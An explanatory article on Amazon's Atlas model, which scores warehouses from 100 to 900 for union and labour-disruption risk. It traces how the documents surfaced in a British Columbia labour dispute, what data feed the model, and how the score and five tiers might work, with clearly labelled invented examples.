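# Amazon's Atlas system: the data it uses and how it scores warehouses for union risk

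## Where the Atlas documents came from and what they contain

Atlas is a forecasting model that Amazon uses to estimate how likely workers at each warehouse are to organise a union or disrupt work. It uses hundreds of data points, including workers' comments on internal and public message boards, injury records and staff turnover, to give each warehouse a score between 100 and 900, with lower scores meaning higher risk. Amazon also sorts its warehouses into five tiers, from Tier 1, where organising is under way or imminent, to Tier 5, where the company sees no immediate risk. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) quotes training material in which Amazon calls Atlas "a labour risk framework to clarify how Amazon evaluates emerging workforce issues". The name seems to have first become public in September 2026, through papers from a labour dispute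 in British Columbia.

### The union drive at YVR2

The dispute concerns one Amazon warehouse, YVR2, in Delta, outside Vancouver. Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, started organising there in June 2023. It wanted certification, a labour board's formal recognition of a union as the workers' bargaining agent. Amazon had no duty to bargain with Unifor unless the board certified it.

Amazon's scores are hard to follow without knowing how a union gains recognition, which differs from country to country. Canada leaves most labour law to the provinces. In British Columbia, organisers collect signed membership cards. The province's Labour Relations Board certifies the union without a vote if at least 55 per cent of the workforce has signed, and holds a vote if between 45 and 55 per cent has.

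In the United States, workers can get a union election if 30 per cent of them sign union cards. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs the election, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast to win. The Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union lost an election at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, in April 2021, by 1,798 votes to 738, according to New Labor Forum's *Organized Labor & Worker Organizing*. Winning an election does not guarantee a contract. Workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island in New York, voted for a union in 2022. According to *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026), Amazon has refused to bargain with them, even after the NLRB ordered it to in April 2026.

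A British union seeking recognition first asks the employer. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body, which may order a ballot. The GMB, a large general union, came closest to recognition at Amazon's warehouse near Coventry in July 2024. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) reports that the union lost by 28 votes, with around 2,600 workers taking part.

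In all three countries, much of the organizing happens before any official count of union support, and Amazon aims its scoring largely at that early period. Rosenblum found that the company logs union card signing as a "high severity" event, in the same class as protests and work stoppages. Fong lists active card signing as one characteristic of a Tier 1 site.

Unifor applied for certification at YVR2 on 10 April 2024, withdrew six days later and applied again on 21 May (Press, 2026, *Amazon's Organizing Map*). On 10 July 2025 the Board bypassed the ordinary routes and certified the union without a vote, as a remedy for Amazon's unlawful interference in the drive, which included hiring extra staff to dilute the union's support. A company spokeswoman called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law" (The Canadian Press, 2025, *Amazon's bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers' unionization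 rejected*). That October, The Logic (2025), a Canadian business news outlet, reported that Amazon had asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to overturn the ruling.

Bargaining began the same month and stalled. On 4 August 2026, the British Columbia Labour Relations Board sent the two sides to first-contract arbitration, in which an outside arbitrator sets the terms of a union's first agreement (*Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC*, 2026). Andres Barker, the Board's associate chair, found that Amazon's conduct before and after certification had affected the parties' ability to reach a deal. The arbitrator set the terms on 13 November. They cover about 800 workers for three years and raise hourly pay to 29 Canadian dollars by the end, according to Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026). *BC Amazon Workers Get Ground-Breaking First Collective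 Agreement* (Phan Nay, 2026) gives the same length and wage.

The contract may not last, because some employees had applied to end Unifor's certification. As of August, the Board had held a vote but sealed the ballot box while it considered whether the application could go ahead, according to *The Odyssey*, a commentary by Doorey, a professor of work law at York University in Toronto. If the application proceeds and the workers have voted Unifor out, the contract is void. Unifor did not mention the application when it announced the contract.

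### How the papers became public

The Atlas file came out of a separate part of this litigation. In September 2025 Unifor filed two unfair labour practice complaints, which unions and employers use to accuse each other of breaking the labour code. According to The Logic (2025), Unifor alleged that Amazon had subverted the Board's orders, displayed anti-union messages on its internal systems and denied the Delta workers an annual raise. In February 2026 the Board upheld the complaint about the raise.

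During hearings on the remaining complaints, Unifor asked the Board to consider four internal Amazon documents, used in part to train managers, and to let the union question an Amazon witness about them. Unifor argued the documents could help show whether hostility to unions had motivated the company's conduct. Amazon objected that the documents were legally irrelevant, and in May 2026 the Board agreed because Unifor's original complaints had not mentioned training. This account comes from Sagan's *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (The Logic, 1 June 2026).

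Sagan does not name Atlas, but the papers are almost certainly the same documents. They match the later descriptions closely, with charts of Tier 1 and Tier 2 sites (Delta is in Tier 1) and advice to managers about finding "informal leaders" on the warehouse floor.

It is a little less clear how Unifor obtained the documents. Rosenblum writes that the proceedings required Amazon to give them to the Board and the union, but does not identify a specific order. Fong adds that they were produced in public hearings, that no order sealed them, and that Unifor supplied the copies. Both accounts are compatible with the May ruling, because the Board excluded the documents from evidence on relevance grounds, which did not make them secret.

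The ruling affects how far readers can rely on the file, because Unifor wanted to question an Amazon witness about the documents and could not. Justin Gniposky, the union's organising director, told Sagan that the union might ask for reconsideration. Unless that succeeded, nobody from Amazon has had to explain the file to the Board. Barker's reasons for ordering arbitration in August rest on the 2025 findings and the dispute over the raise, not on the file.

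The file came from hearings at the Board, an administrative tribunal that applies the province's labour code. Several reports wrongly describe the hearings as a court case. Breese refers to a "court battle", and Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026) refers to "court proceedings". The mistake is understandable because Amazon was also challenging the certification in court at the time.

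### What is in the file

Most of the file covers subjects other than forecasting. Rosenblum counts more than 100 pages on how Amazon trains frontline managers to deal with unions, and says the Atlas material starts on page 19. Breese calls that material an appendix. Both could be right if the copy in circulation combines several documents and the appendix belongs to an early one. Fong names two of the slide decks in the file, "Amazon Employee Relations" and "Employee Relations 101". The Employee Relations department handles workers' grievances and Amazon's responses to union activity. Press reproduces a slide from a third deck, on leadership training.

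Amazon prepared the slides for managers in Canada, and they refer to Canadian law throughout. Managers learn one acronym for what they must not do during a union drive (TIPS: threaten, interrogate, promise, spy) and another for what they may do (FORE: facts, opinions, rules, experience). In one example from the training, described by Press, a manager who overhears workers planning a union meeting at a nearby Applebee's should not then go to eat there for the first time.

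What a manager may say also depends on the province. In Alberta and Ontario, where employers have more freedom to give their views, Amazon tells managers they are "expected to share the opinion" that unions are not the best choice for its employees, according to Sagan. Fong infers that Amazon trains managers more aggressively in countries with weaker labour law, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the Canadian slides.

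The Atlas material reaches well beyond Canada. It includes a description of the model and its tiers, followed by spreadsheets of warehouses in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. For individual sites Amazon recorded a tier, the Labor Continuity Score (its name for the number between 100 and 900), the union or group of workers doing the organising, and the subjects of workers' complaints. Rosenblum also describes a month-over-month trend, with the words "Risk Increase" in a bright red box for one warehouse. Sixteen sites appear in Tier 1. There is a regional analysis as well, covering three months of comments on Voice of the Associate, the internal board where workers post concerns and managers answer. ("Associate" is Amazon's word for an hourly warehouse worker.)

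Press dates the data behind the lists to 2024, and Rosenblum dates the documents to the same year. YVR2's place in Tier 1 is consistent with that date, since Unifor filed both of its applications there in the spring of 2024. The lists therefore show where Amazon saw union risk at the time, and a warehouse may have moved several tiers since. The model still appears to be in use. When Breese asked about it in October 2026, Amazon's spokesperson described Atlas in the present tense, as a tool that works at the level of whole buildings and helps the company see where workers need support.

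### Who has read it, and how far to rely on them

The file became public in parts over four and a half months. Fong's article in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, was the first to name Atlas.

| Date (2026) | Reporter | Outlet | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Sagan | The Logic | The tier charts, Delta's place in Tier 1, and the Board's refusal to consider the documents; no mention of Atlas by name |
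| 14 September | Fong | Jacobin | The name Atlas, the tiers and the score, the manager training, and the route by which the file became public |
| 16 September | Press | The Alex Press, a newsletter | The 2024 date of the data, entries for named warehouses, and a comparison with the Board's findings on YVR2 |
| 30 September | Rosenblum | Truthout | The kinds of data that go into the model, the severity ratings and the monthly trends |
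| 16 October | Breese | openDemocracy | The two British warehouses in Tier 1, reactions from workers and a lawyer, and Amazon's account of Atlas |

Novara Media followed on 19 October with a short piece that draws heavily on openDemocracy's.

Published claims about the file therefore depend on a few people's readings of it. The score ranges that separate the tiers come from Fong. The list of inputs comes mainly from Rosenblum, with some support from Breese, and the entries for individual warehouses come from Press and Rosenblum. Jacobin, Truthout and openDemocracy all link to a copy of the file, so readers can at least check their quotations.

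The readings are not fully independent. Rosenblum describes Fong as a colleague at the Center for Work and Democracy, and both worked from copies supplied by Unifor, which was fighting Amazon before the Board at the time. Most of the outlets are on the political left and sympathise with unions. Press explicitly suggests that the Teamsters, the American union trying to organise Amazon, could use the lists. The Logic, a business publication, is the exception, and Sagan's account of the tiers agrees with the others. Amazon's reply to Breese is also evidence that the file is authentic, because the company objected to the word "surveillance" and explained what Atlas is for but did not call the documents false.

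Published interpretations of the documents call for more caution than direct quotations from them. Rosenblum writes that Atlas measures unrest at worksites "around the world", whereas Breese and Novara Media mention only three countries. Rosenblum also dates the start of bargaining at YVR2 to December 2025, two months later than the date given by the British Columbia Labour Relations Board. These errors are small, but they appear in the most detailed published account of what goes into the model. That account is based on slides written to teach managers how to read the scores, rather than on a technical description of how Amazon calculates them.

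## What goes into the model: worker feedback, Reddit posts and workplace records

Amazon's "hundreds of data points" are probably individual measurements rather than kinds of information, because the reporters who have read the file describe only about a dozen kinds. Rosenblum gives the longest list, Breese gives a shorter one consistent with it, and Sagan describes two of the same sources.

| Input | Where it comes from | How often | Who reports it |
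|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Employees who work at a screen | Daily | Rosenblum, Breese |
| Voice of the Associate (VOA) posts | Workers who choose to post | Whenever they post | Rosenblum, Sagan |
| Reddit posts | Anyone with an account | Whenever they post | Rosenblum, Breese, Sagan |
| Injuries, training, tenure, turnover, indoor temperature | Presumably Amazon's own records | Not disclosed | Rosenblum; Breese in general terms |
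| Minimum wage, local economy, outdoor temperature, nearby union activity | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Rosenblum |
| Organising and industrial action | Managers who notice it | As it happens | Rosenblum, Breese |

### Survey answers

Connections, Amazon's workplace survey, is the steadiest source of data. Fong says anyone at a computer or workstation device gets one question a day. Amazon compiles the answers, analyses them with machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote) and summarises them for managers.

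Fong found this description in a training deck, where Amazon lists Connections as one of several ways it hears from staff. Rosenblum lists workers' answers to daily digital questions among Atlas's inputs. These questions match Connections so closely that they are almost certainly the same program. Breese also reports that the model uses responses to internal feedback surveys.

Breese reproduces one survey question, which asked an employee in the United States how much they agreed with the statement "I am optimistic about the future of AI at Amazon." Amazon could score such answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree" and average them for each warehouse. That takes only arithmetic, so the machine learning Fong mentions is presumably used for something more, such as sorting written comments or finding combinations of answers that tend to come before trouble. Nobody outside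 the company knows which. It is also unclear whether Atlas uses the answers themselves or the summaries that managers read.

The survey's main strength is its volume. If half of the roughly 800 workers at YVR2 answered on a given day, Amazon would have 400 answers from that building alone, far more than a message board is likely to produce. But Fong gives no response rate, and the people who skip the question may well differ from those who answer it. Workers whose jobs keep them away from a screen may rarely or never see the question.

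A more serious problem is that workers have reason to be guarded. They are answering their employer's question on their employer's device during a shift, and many will assume that a manager can find out what they said. This could distort comparisons between warehouses as well as the overall average, because workers may give the blandest answers in the warehouses where they distrust management most, which would make those warehouses look calmer than they are.

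The usefulness of worker feedback also depends on which questions Amazon asks. A worker's view of AI is weak evidence of whether that worker would sign a union card. If Amazon changes the question from day to day, it can track trends only on the questions it repeats.

### Posts on Voice of the Associate

Workers choose what to write about on VOA, which the National Labor Relations Board describes as a set of digital message boards. Some employees posted there during the union campaign at JFK8, Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, according to the Board's decision about compulsory meetings Amazon held during that campaign.

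According to Rosenblum, Amazon uses AI to find recurring phrases and "common keywords" in what workers write, so that managers can examine which part of the workforce is driving a discussion. The model also uses the number of upvotes and other responses to a comment, and whether they are positive, negative or neutral. This partly makes up for the small number of people who post, because a worker who would never write a complaint may still upvote one. Rosenblum describes VOA and Reddit together, so it is hard to tell which of them supplies the upvotes.

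Press reports that Amazon's three-month analysis of VOA found mostly negative comments in every region the company tracked. Amazon sorted the comments into themes, which it apparently calls "voice vectors". The top theme in 60 per cent of North American regions was treatment by process assistants, hourly workers who help supervise and direct others. Workers complained of favouritism, disrespect and rudeness, and Amazon's summary linked this behaviour to "a toxic workplace environment and overall low morale".

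The 60 per cent figure refers to regions, and the share of comments about process assistants could be much smaller. If comments were spread over ten themes, for example, the most common theme could account for only 15 per cent.

The negative tone is also of limited use as a warning sign, because a board for raising concerns will attract complaints even in a well-run building. If comments are mostly negative everywhere, Amazon would have to look at differences between buildings and changes over time to distinguish a warehouse on the verge of a union drive from one with ordinary grumbling. Sagan's account is consistent with this, since it describes the warning sign as a spike in negative chatter rather than a high level of it. The caption on Fong's article in Jacobin also refers to Amazon tracking worker sentiment month over month.

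The complaints listed for individual buildings vary in style. For LDJ5, a sorting centre across the street from JFK8, Rosenblum quotes a list of broad labels such as "rest breaks" and "equipment", which look like choices from a fixed menu. The entries Press reports are often more particular:

- music playlists and noise at SNJ1 in New Jersey
- women's restrooms at SOR3 in Portland
- shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries at SWF1 in New York State

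Music playlists are an unlikely topic for a list written in advance, so Amazon may have software that builds themes from the comments, or staff may write some entries by hand. VOA seems the most likely source of these complaints, but managers could also have heard them in person.

Managers read and reply to posts on VOA, so workers who are quietly planning a union drive have little reason to discuss it there. The board is therefore more useful for detecting grievances before a drive, or open argument once a campaign is public, than the private conversations in between. A few frequent posters can also dominate it. If ten people write most of the comments in a building of a thousand, the themes mainly reflect those ten people's concerns.

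### Reddit posts

Amazon also collects comments from outside the company. Rosenblum refers to external forums "including Reddit", but neither Rosenblum nor Breese identifies a particular Reddit forum. r/AmazonFC, where warehouse workers discuss their jobs, is an obvious candidate (FC stands for fulfilment centre). Fong links to a thread there about Connections questions, but only to illustrate the survey, so the link is not evidence that Amazon monitors the forum.

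Reddit users write under pseudonyms, which makes their posts more candid but harder to link to a warehouse. Amazon needs that link because its stated aim is "to understand the tenor of the discussion at the site level". The simplest way would be to search for posts that mention a site code or a town, but this would miss general complaints about pay or heat. Workers who want to stay anonymous also have good reason not to name their building. Software could instead guess where someone works from their other posts. That would be more intrusive and more prone to error, and no published account suggests that Amazon does it.

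Even when a post names a building, the writer may not work inside it. Another Truthout article, on Amazon's use of AI to manage its workforce, says delivery drivers across the United States reported in Reddit groups that an AI system had fired them. Some drivers work for contractors and would not be part of a warehouse union. Former employees, union staff and managers can also post, and nobody has to prove where they work before upvoting a complaint. One person could make workers at a building seem more discontented than they are by posting about it repeatedly.

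Reddit is probably more useful for spotting issues than for comparing buildings. If Amazon changed its attendance rules and angry posts appeared the same evening, the company would learn that some workers disliked the change, even without knowing where they worked. Amazon describes this kind of use in the file when it tells managers that the data let them "look around corners to identify developing themes". A measure for one warehouse requires enough posts about that building, from people who work there, in every period that Amazon wants to compare.

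### How comments become numbers

Amazon must convert written comments into numbers before a forecasting model can use them. It has not disclosed its method. The usual approach starts by assigning each comment to a building and a period, such as a month. Software then labels the comment's topic and classifies its tone as positive, neutral or negative. The software may be trained on comments that people have already labelled, or it may use a language model that has been given a list of topics.

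The remaining steps are counting and averaging. If each positive comment counts as +1, each neutral one as 0 and each negative one as −1, then:

average sentiment = (positive comments − negative comments) ÷ all comments

The figures below are invented. They describe two imaginary warehouses, each with 1,000 workers.

| Invented warehouse and month | Comments | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average sentiment |
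|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A, March | 20 | 3 | 5 | 12 | −0.45 |
| Warehouse A, April | 40 | 4 | 6 | 30 | −0.65 |
| Warehouse B, April | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1.00 |

Warehouse A gets worse between March and April, as its average falls and its negative comments rise from 12 to 30. Warehouse B has the lowest average of all, but it is based on only four comments, which one unhappy person could have written.

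Statisticians often adjust averages from small samples towards the overall average. Suppose the company-wide average is −0.50, and the software adds 20 imaginary comments at that level to each building's total. Warehouse A's April figure becomes −36 ÷ 60, or −0.60, and Warehouse B's becomes −14 ÷ 24, or about −0.58. Warehouse A now looks slightly worse than Warehouse B, which is more sensible because there is much more evidence about A. It is not known whether Amazon makes a correction like this, but without one, the scores of its smallest buildings and those with the fewest comments would tend to swing most from month to month.

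Counting upvotes can also change a warehouse's top theme. Suppose that 15 of Warehouse A's 30 negative comments in April concern process assistants, nine concern heat and six concern pay, so process assistants are the top theme. The comments about heat attracted 40 upvotes, those about process assistants 10 and those about pay five. If each upvote counts as much as a comment, heat leads with 49, followed by process assistants with 25 and pay with 11.

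Software also misclassifies some comments. A crude program might count the complaint "Great, another night with no fans" as praise because it contains the word "great". Such errors would distort comparisons between buildings only slightly if they were equally common everywhere. They distort comparisons more when workers at one site use more sarcasm, or write in a language the software handles badly, because that site's figure then changes for reasons unrelated to the mood there.

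### Workplace records and local conditions

Much of the data that goes into Atlas comes from workplace records rather than expressed opinions. Rosenblum lists health and safety incidents, from simple first-aid cases to serious injuries, along with employees' completed training, job tenure and turnover. Rosenblum's account is the main evidence that Atlas uses safety and turnover records. Breese mentions only broader workplace information, which is consistent with Rosenblum's list but too general to confirm it.

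These records avoid the problem of guarded answers, but it isn't always clear how they relate to union risk. High turnover, for example, could be a warning, because workers unhappy enough to leave may also be unhappy enough to organise. But it could also lower the risk, because a union drive takes months and organisers lose support every time someone who has signed a card quits.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that high turnover at Amazon weakens workers' bargaining power and thwarts organising. It cites a 2020 National Employment Law Project report on California counties with Amazon fulfilment centres. Annual turnover among all warehouse workers in those counties, including those at other companies, rose from 38.1 per cent in 2011, the year before Amazon opened its first fulfilment centre in the state, to 100.9 per cent in 2017.

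If the institute is right, Amazon could seriously misjudge union risk by assuming that higher turnover always raises it. Workers in a warehouse with high turnover might be miserable and still hard to organise, while those in a stable workforce might have fewer complaints but stronger ties to each other. A model could learn from past campaigns whether turnover raises or lowers risk, or combine turnover with tenure to separate the two cases. How Atlas handles this is not public.

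Including first-aid cases in safety records gives Amazon more incidents to count, which helps when serious injuries at a single building are rare. But minor injuries appear in the records only if someone reports them, so a site where managers encourage reporting could look more dangerous than one where workers treat such injuries themselves without reporting them.

Amazon also feeds in the temperature inside and outside each warehouse. This is relevant to a forecast of union activity because "temperature" is one of the complaints Amazon recorded at LDJ5. Temperature readings also give earlier warning than message board posts, since Amazon can see a building heating up before anybody posts about it.

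Other inputs describe the area around the warehouse, including the local minimum wage and other economic conditions, presumably because these affect how Amazon's pay compares with what workers could earn elsewhere. These figures help little in comparing two warehouses in the same town, since both get the same values. Minimum wages also change too rarely to explain why a warehouse's risk rises from one month to the next.

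Distance from other union activity is a more specific measure. Amazon might want it because workers at neighbouring buildings can share organisers and hear about each other's disputes, so a campaign at one building is a reasonable warning of a campaign at the other. For example, the union that started at JFK8 in April 2021 later began organising at neighbouring LDJ5, according to the National Labor Relations Board.

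Many of these inputs are likely to move together. A hot summer in a badly ventilated building could raise the indoor temperature and lead to more first-aid cases, resignations and angry posts in the same month. The model would then have four signals of one problem. Much of the information in its hundreds of data points may therefore be redundant.

### Organising and past industrial action

Amazon keeps a separate record of the organising activity its managers detect. Rosenblum explains that it logs each instance as an "employee relations event" and gives it a severity score. "High severity" events include card signing, protests, work stoppages, sickouts (in which workers call in sick together) and groups of workers taking demands to management. The record also covers other types of event, but the published accounts do not explain how Amazon grades them.

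Several entries in the spreadsheets record this information for individual sites. Press reports that Amazon noted a "Card Solicitation Attempt" involving the Teamsters at DDT6 in Pontiac, Michigan. Novara Media reports that the file lists an earlier strike at EMA4 in Sutton Coldfield, near Birmingham. Breese also lists previous industrial action among the model's inputs.

Past action is probably the easiest input to interpret, because workers who have already gone on strike have shown that they can organise one. At a building where nothing has happened yet, Amazon has to rely on comments and workplace records, which are much less direct evidence.

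The log is also more reliable for events that are easy to see. A strike is obvious, but workers can sign union cards in a car park or at home, and a manager may hear about it weeks later or not at all. Because the log records what managers notice, a building with an attentive manager could look riskier than an identical one with a less attentive manager. Amazon trains managers to spot signs of union activity, so some increases in recorded events could come from better detection.

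It is unknown how long an event remains in the calculation. Workers at DDT6 went on strike in July 2023, during Prime Week, Amazon's summer sale, and the data in the file date from 2024. If an old strike counted as heavily as a new one, a building could keep a high union-risk score after most of the strikers had left. At the turnover rates reported in California, that many could leave within a year or two.

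### Meetings and site walks

The training slides also describe ways of listening to workers that nobody has linked directly to Atlas. Fong lists all-hands meetings, "standups" (short meetings before a shift) and "gembas" (walks around the site by managers). Amazon presents even birthday parties as a chance to gather feedback. The same list includes Connections and VOA, which do feed the model.

Fong nearly makes that connection, writing that these feedback mechanisms keep Amazon highly aware of organising campaigns and then discussing the Atlas rankings. The company as a whole may well be that aware, but this does not show that anyone enters notes from a stand-up meeting into the model. Rosenblum's list includes workers' feedback on management, which Amazon could collect in conversation, although surveys and VOA are more likely sources.

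Conversations can still reach Atlas indirectly. Sagan reports that, in the documents, Amazon asks staff to talk often with "informal leaders", employees who influence their co-workers, in the hope that they will volunteer useful information. If one of them mentions during a site walk that people are signing union cards, the manager can report it and Amazon can log it as an employee relations event. The remark would then count towards the building's score, even if the worker had never answered a survey or posted online.

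## How a warehouse gets its score and tier

Atlas scores warehouses from 100 to 900, with lower scores meaning more risk. Fong compares a score of 100 to a "five-alarm" revolt and equates 900 with low levels of activity. According to Breese, Amazon's training file describes higher scores as "better" for the company's leadership.

### What the score forecasts

According to Breese, Amazon wants to predict attempts to form a union, sit-ins and other "disruptive labour events". A sit-in may start because of one hot afternoon and end the same day, whereas a union drive usually takes months and may never interrupt work. Two warehouses could both score 250, one because of a slow card-signing campaign and the other because the night shift is close to walking out. A manager would need the rest of the spreadsheet, with its notes on organisers and complaints, to tell them apart.

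The name Labor Continuity Score probably explains why a high score is good for Amazon, since it suggests the score measures how likely work is to continue undisturbed. Michael Newman, a partner at the London law firm Leigh Day, told Breese that the word "better" makes clear "they think the union is bad". The word alone doesn't quite prove this, because the score also covers disruption that almost any employer would want to avoid. But Amazon's definition of Tier 1 supports Newman's reading, because workers can put a building in the highest risk class by signing union cards, even if nobody stops work.

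Amazon's description of Atlas as a "labour risk framework" suggests the same thing. In the same passage, which Rosenblum and Novara Media both quote, the company lists "labour union targets" and "internal or external labour threats" among the things it evaluates. The "targets" are probably buildings that unions are trying to organise. Amazon makes a similar distinction between internal and external threats in its site lists, where it records some organisers as "Internal Activists" and others as outside unions.

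### The Labor Continuity Score and Atlas

Reporters use different names for the score. Fong and Press call it the Labor Continuity Score, Rosenblum calls it a "labour score", and Breese refers to a risk score that Atlas assigns. These are almost certainly the same score. Fong, Press and Breese give the same range and agree on which end means higher risk, all of them were reading the same file, and Amazon has no obvious reason to keep two scores for each building on identical scales.

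Fong comes closest to explicitly linking Atlas to the Labor Continuity Score. Fong writes that Amazon ranks its facilities in tiers "following the 'Atlas' model", and that the forecasting model that moves sites between tiers assigns the Labor Continuity Score. None of the reporters quotes Amazon equating the two, so the match is a strong inference. Amazon may use "Atlas" for the whole framework, including the tiers, and "Labor Continuity Score" for the number alone, which would not change what the scores mean.

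### The five tiers

The published accounts define the top and bottom of the tier system much better than the middle.

| Tier | Wording quoted from the file | How reporters describe it | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "future activity is imminent"; "direct 3rd party, i.e., union, campaign" | Workers are signing cards or a campaign is active | Not reported |
| 2 | "high risk" | Amazon predicts the site will eventually become Tier 1 | 200 to 300 |
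| 3 | None reported | Amazon considers labour activity possible | Not reported |
| 4 | None reported | Lower risk | Not reported |
| 5 | "no immediate perceived risk" | Facilities with high scores | Not reported |

The Tier 2 range and the descriptions of Tiers 2, 3 and 4 come from Fong. Rosenblum and Breese both quote the Tier 5 description and the first phrase of the Tier 1 description, and Press quotes the second phrase.

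If Amazon had divided the scale into five equal bands, each would be 160 points wide and Tier 2 would run from 260 to 420. Tier 2 is narrower than that, so the company must have chosen its thresholds some other way. It may have looked for the score below which trouble became much more common. It may also have limited the riskier tiers to the number of buildings its specialists could handle, since Rosenblum reports that they concentrate on Tiers 1 and 2.

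Any fixed threshold hides some changes and exaggerates others. A warehouse whose score falls from 295 to 205 stays in Tier 2, while one that slips from 301 to 299 changes tier even though its score has barely changed. The monthly trends in the spreadsheets would help managers notice large drops within a tier.

### Whether the score decides the tier

The two descriptions of Tier 1 are hard to reconcile, because "future activity is imminent" means activity has not started, but workers who are signing cards have already started.

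Reporters also differ on how a warehouse ends up in a tier. Breese writes that the tiers "appear" to be based on the Atlas score. Rosenblum writes that the scale is broken down into tiers, which would make each tier a band of scores. Fong writes that the forecasting model moves sites into and out of Tiers 2 to 5, but doesn't mention Tier 1 in that sentence.

Fong's version is the most specific and probably the best guide. A manager who notices workers signing cards can report it without any forecast, and somebody could then place the building in Tier 1 whatever its score. The site lists are consistent with this. In the Tier 1 entries that Press describes, Amazon names a union or a group of workers organising, whereas Press mentions only complaints for the Tier 2 sites.

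The phrase "future activity is imminent" may also be half of a longer definition that includes activity already under way. Without that contrast, the word "future" would be redundant next to "imminent". A definition covering both would resolve the tension.

Buildings could also enter Tier 1 either because Amazon knows of a campaign there or because the model gives them a very low score. Tier 2 starts at 200, so scores from 100 to 200 have no tier unless they belong to Tier 1. A warehouse with no known organising that scored 150 would be too risky for Tier 2, and "future activity is imminent" would describe it well. This is the most natural way to combine the published accounts, although no reporter describes such a rule.

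If any Tier 1 warehouse scored higher than a Tier 2 warehouse, the score alone could not be setting the tier. The only individual score that seems to have been reported is for DJT6 in Riverside, California, which Press says had the lowest score in Tier 2, at 223. That fits Fong's range. Anyone with a copy of the file could check the spreadsheets for a Tier 1 score above 223.

If all 16 Tier 1 warehouses scored below 200, that would not show whether Amazon uses a cut-off or places them by hand. Card signing feeds into the model, so an active campaign should lower a building's score in either case.

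Amazon apparently keeps measuring risk after a building reaches Tier 1, since the "Risk Increase" label that Rosenblum describes was beside LDJ5, which was already in Tier 1. It is less clear how a building gets out of Tier 1. Past campaigns do not seem to keep a building there permanently, because Press lists BHM1 in Bessemer, Alabama, in Tier 2 even though workers there had already voted in two union elections.

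### How a formula could produce the score

Rosenblum describes Atlas as a point system built with mathematical modelling. The example below shows how such a system could work. The formula, weights and readings are invented, and Amazon's method may be quite different.

Suppose Amazon converts each input into a reading between 0 (the calmest) and 1 (the most worrying). It gives each input a weight according to its importance, and the weights add up to 1. Then:

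risk = (weight 1 × reading 1) + (weight 2 × reading 2) + … and so on for every input

score = 900 − (800 × risk)

Scores run from 900, for a warehouse with the lowest-risk reading on every measure (a risk of 0), down to 100, for one with the highest-risk reading on every measure (a risk of 1). The table shows an imaginary warehouse before and after its workers start signing union cards.

| Input | Invented weight | Reading before | Reading after |
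|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded organising | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Negative comments | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nearby union activity | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Injuries | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Risk** | | **0.46** | **0.78** |
| **Score** | | **532** | **276** |

The score falls by 256 points to 276, which is within Fong's range for Tier 2. If Amazon used these weights and still wanted every warehouse with active card signing in Tier 1, it would have to add a separate rule. This is one reason a company might combine a score with human judgement.

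A warehouse with no recorded organising and the worst possible reading on the other three inputs has a risk of 0.60 and a score of 420, so with these weights it could never reach Tier 2. A heavy weight on recorded organising therefore makes the score mostly a summary of what managers already know. Reducing that weight would make the score more useful as an early warning, but also more likely to give false alarms about warehouses where workers are unhappy but have no plans to organise.

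Amazon could set the weights by hand, based on its staff's experience. It could also estimate them from past data, by comparing buildings where workers later organised with buildings where they did not. A common method for this, logistic regression, produces a probability between 0 and 1.

The meaning of a score depends on which approach Amazon took. If the company calculated the score as 900 − (800 × probability), DJT6's 223 would mean about an 85 per cent chance of labour activity, and Tier 2 would cover chances from 75 to 87.5 per cent. If Amazon weighted the readings by hand, 223 would show only that the building had worse readings than one with a higher score, not how likely labour activity was.

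A third possibility is that Amazon ranks its buildings and spreads them evenly along the scale. A score of 223 would then mean that about 15 per cent of buildings were at higher risk. The published figures make this unlikely. DJT6 had the lowest score in Tier 2, so only the 16 buildings in Tier 1 should score below it. If those 16 were 15 per cent of the total, Amazon would have only about 104 warehouses in the three countries. It has far more. This reasoning holds only if the model covers all of Amazon's warehouses there and the lists are complete.

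### Whether Atlas is AI

Several reports call Atlas an AI tool, and the reporter Breese describes it as an "in-house AI forecasting tool". None of the published accounts quotes Amazon using the term for Atlas. The company's quoted reply to Breese is about what Atlas is for and does not describe the technology.

The evidence for the label is strongest for the handling of text, because Rosenblum reports AI keyword analysis and Fong reports that machine learning is used on Connections survey answers. But a very simple program can count keywords, and the survey analysis may be separate from Atlas.

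There is less evidence about how Atlas turns the inputs into a score. Fong calls it a "mathematical forecasting model", which could mean a machine-learning system trained on past campaigns, an ordinary statistical regression or a set of weights that Amazon's staff chose. Many people would call the first of these AI but few would call the last that, so "forecasting model" is the safer description of Atlas as a whole. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a chatbot or similar system reads about a warehouse and scores it.

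### What Amazon has not disclosed

The reports contain clues about several parts of the method but omit most of what an outsider would need to reproduce a score.

| Undisclosed detail | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|
| Weights | Amazon grades organising events by severity |
| Type of model | Reporters describe a point system and a mathematical forecasting model |
| Training data, if any | None |
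| Tier thresholds | 200 to 300 for Tier 2 only |
| Update schedule | The spreadsheets show month-over-month trends |
| Forecast period | Amazon uses the words "imminent" and "immediate" |

A lack of training data could be a serious weakness. Amazon has hundreds of data points for each building but few union campaigns to learn from, and only 16 warehouses were in Tier 1 when it compiled the lists. With so few examples, some inputs will, by chance, appear to predict organising. If Amazon checked 200 irrelevant inputs using a statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about ten would look meaningful. Amazon could reduce the problem by including smaller events, such as petitions and walkouts, and by testing the model on campaigns it had not used to build it.

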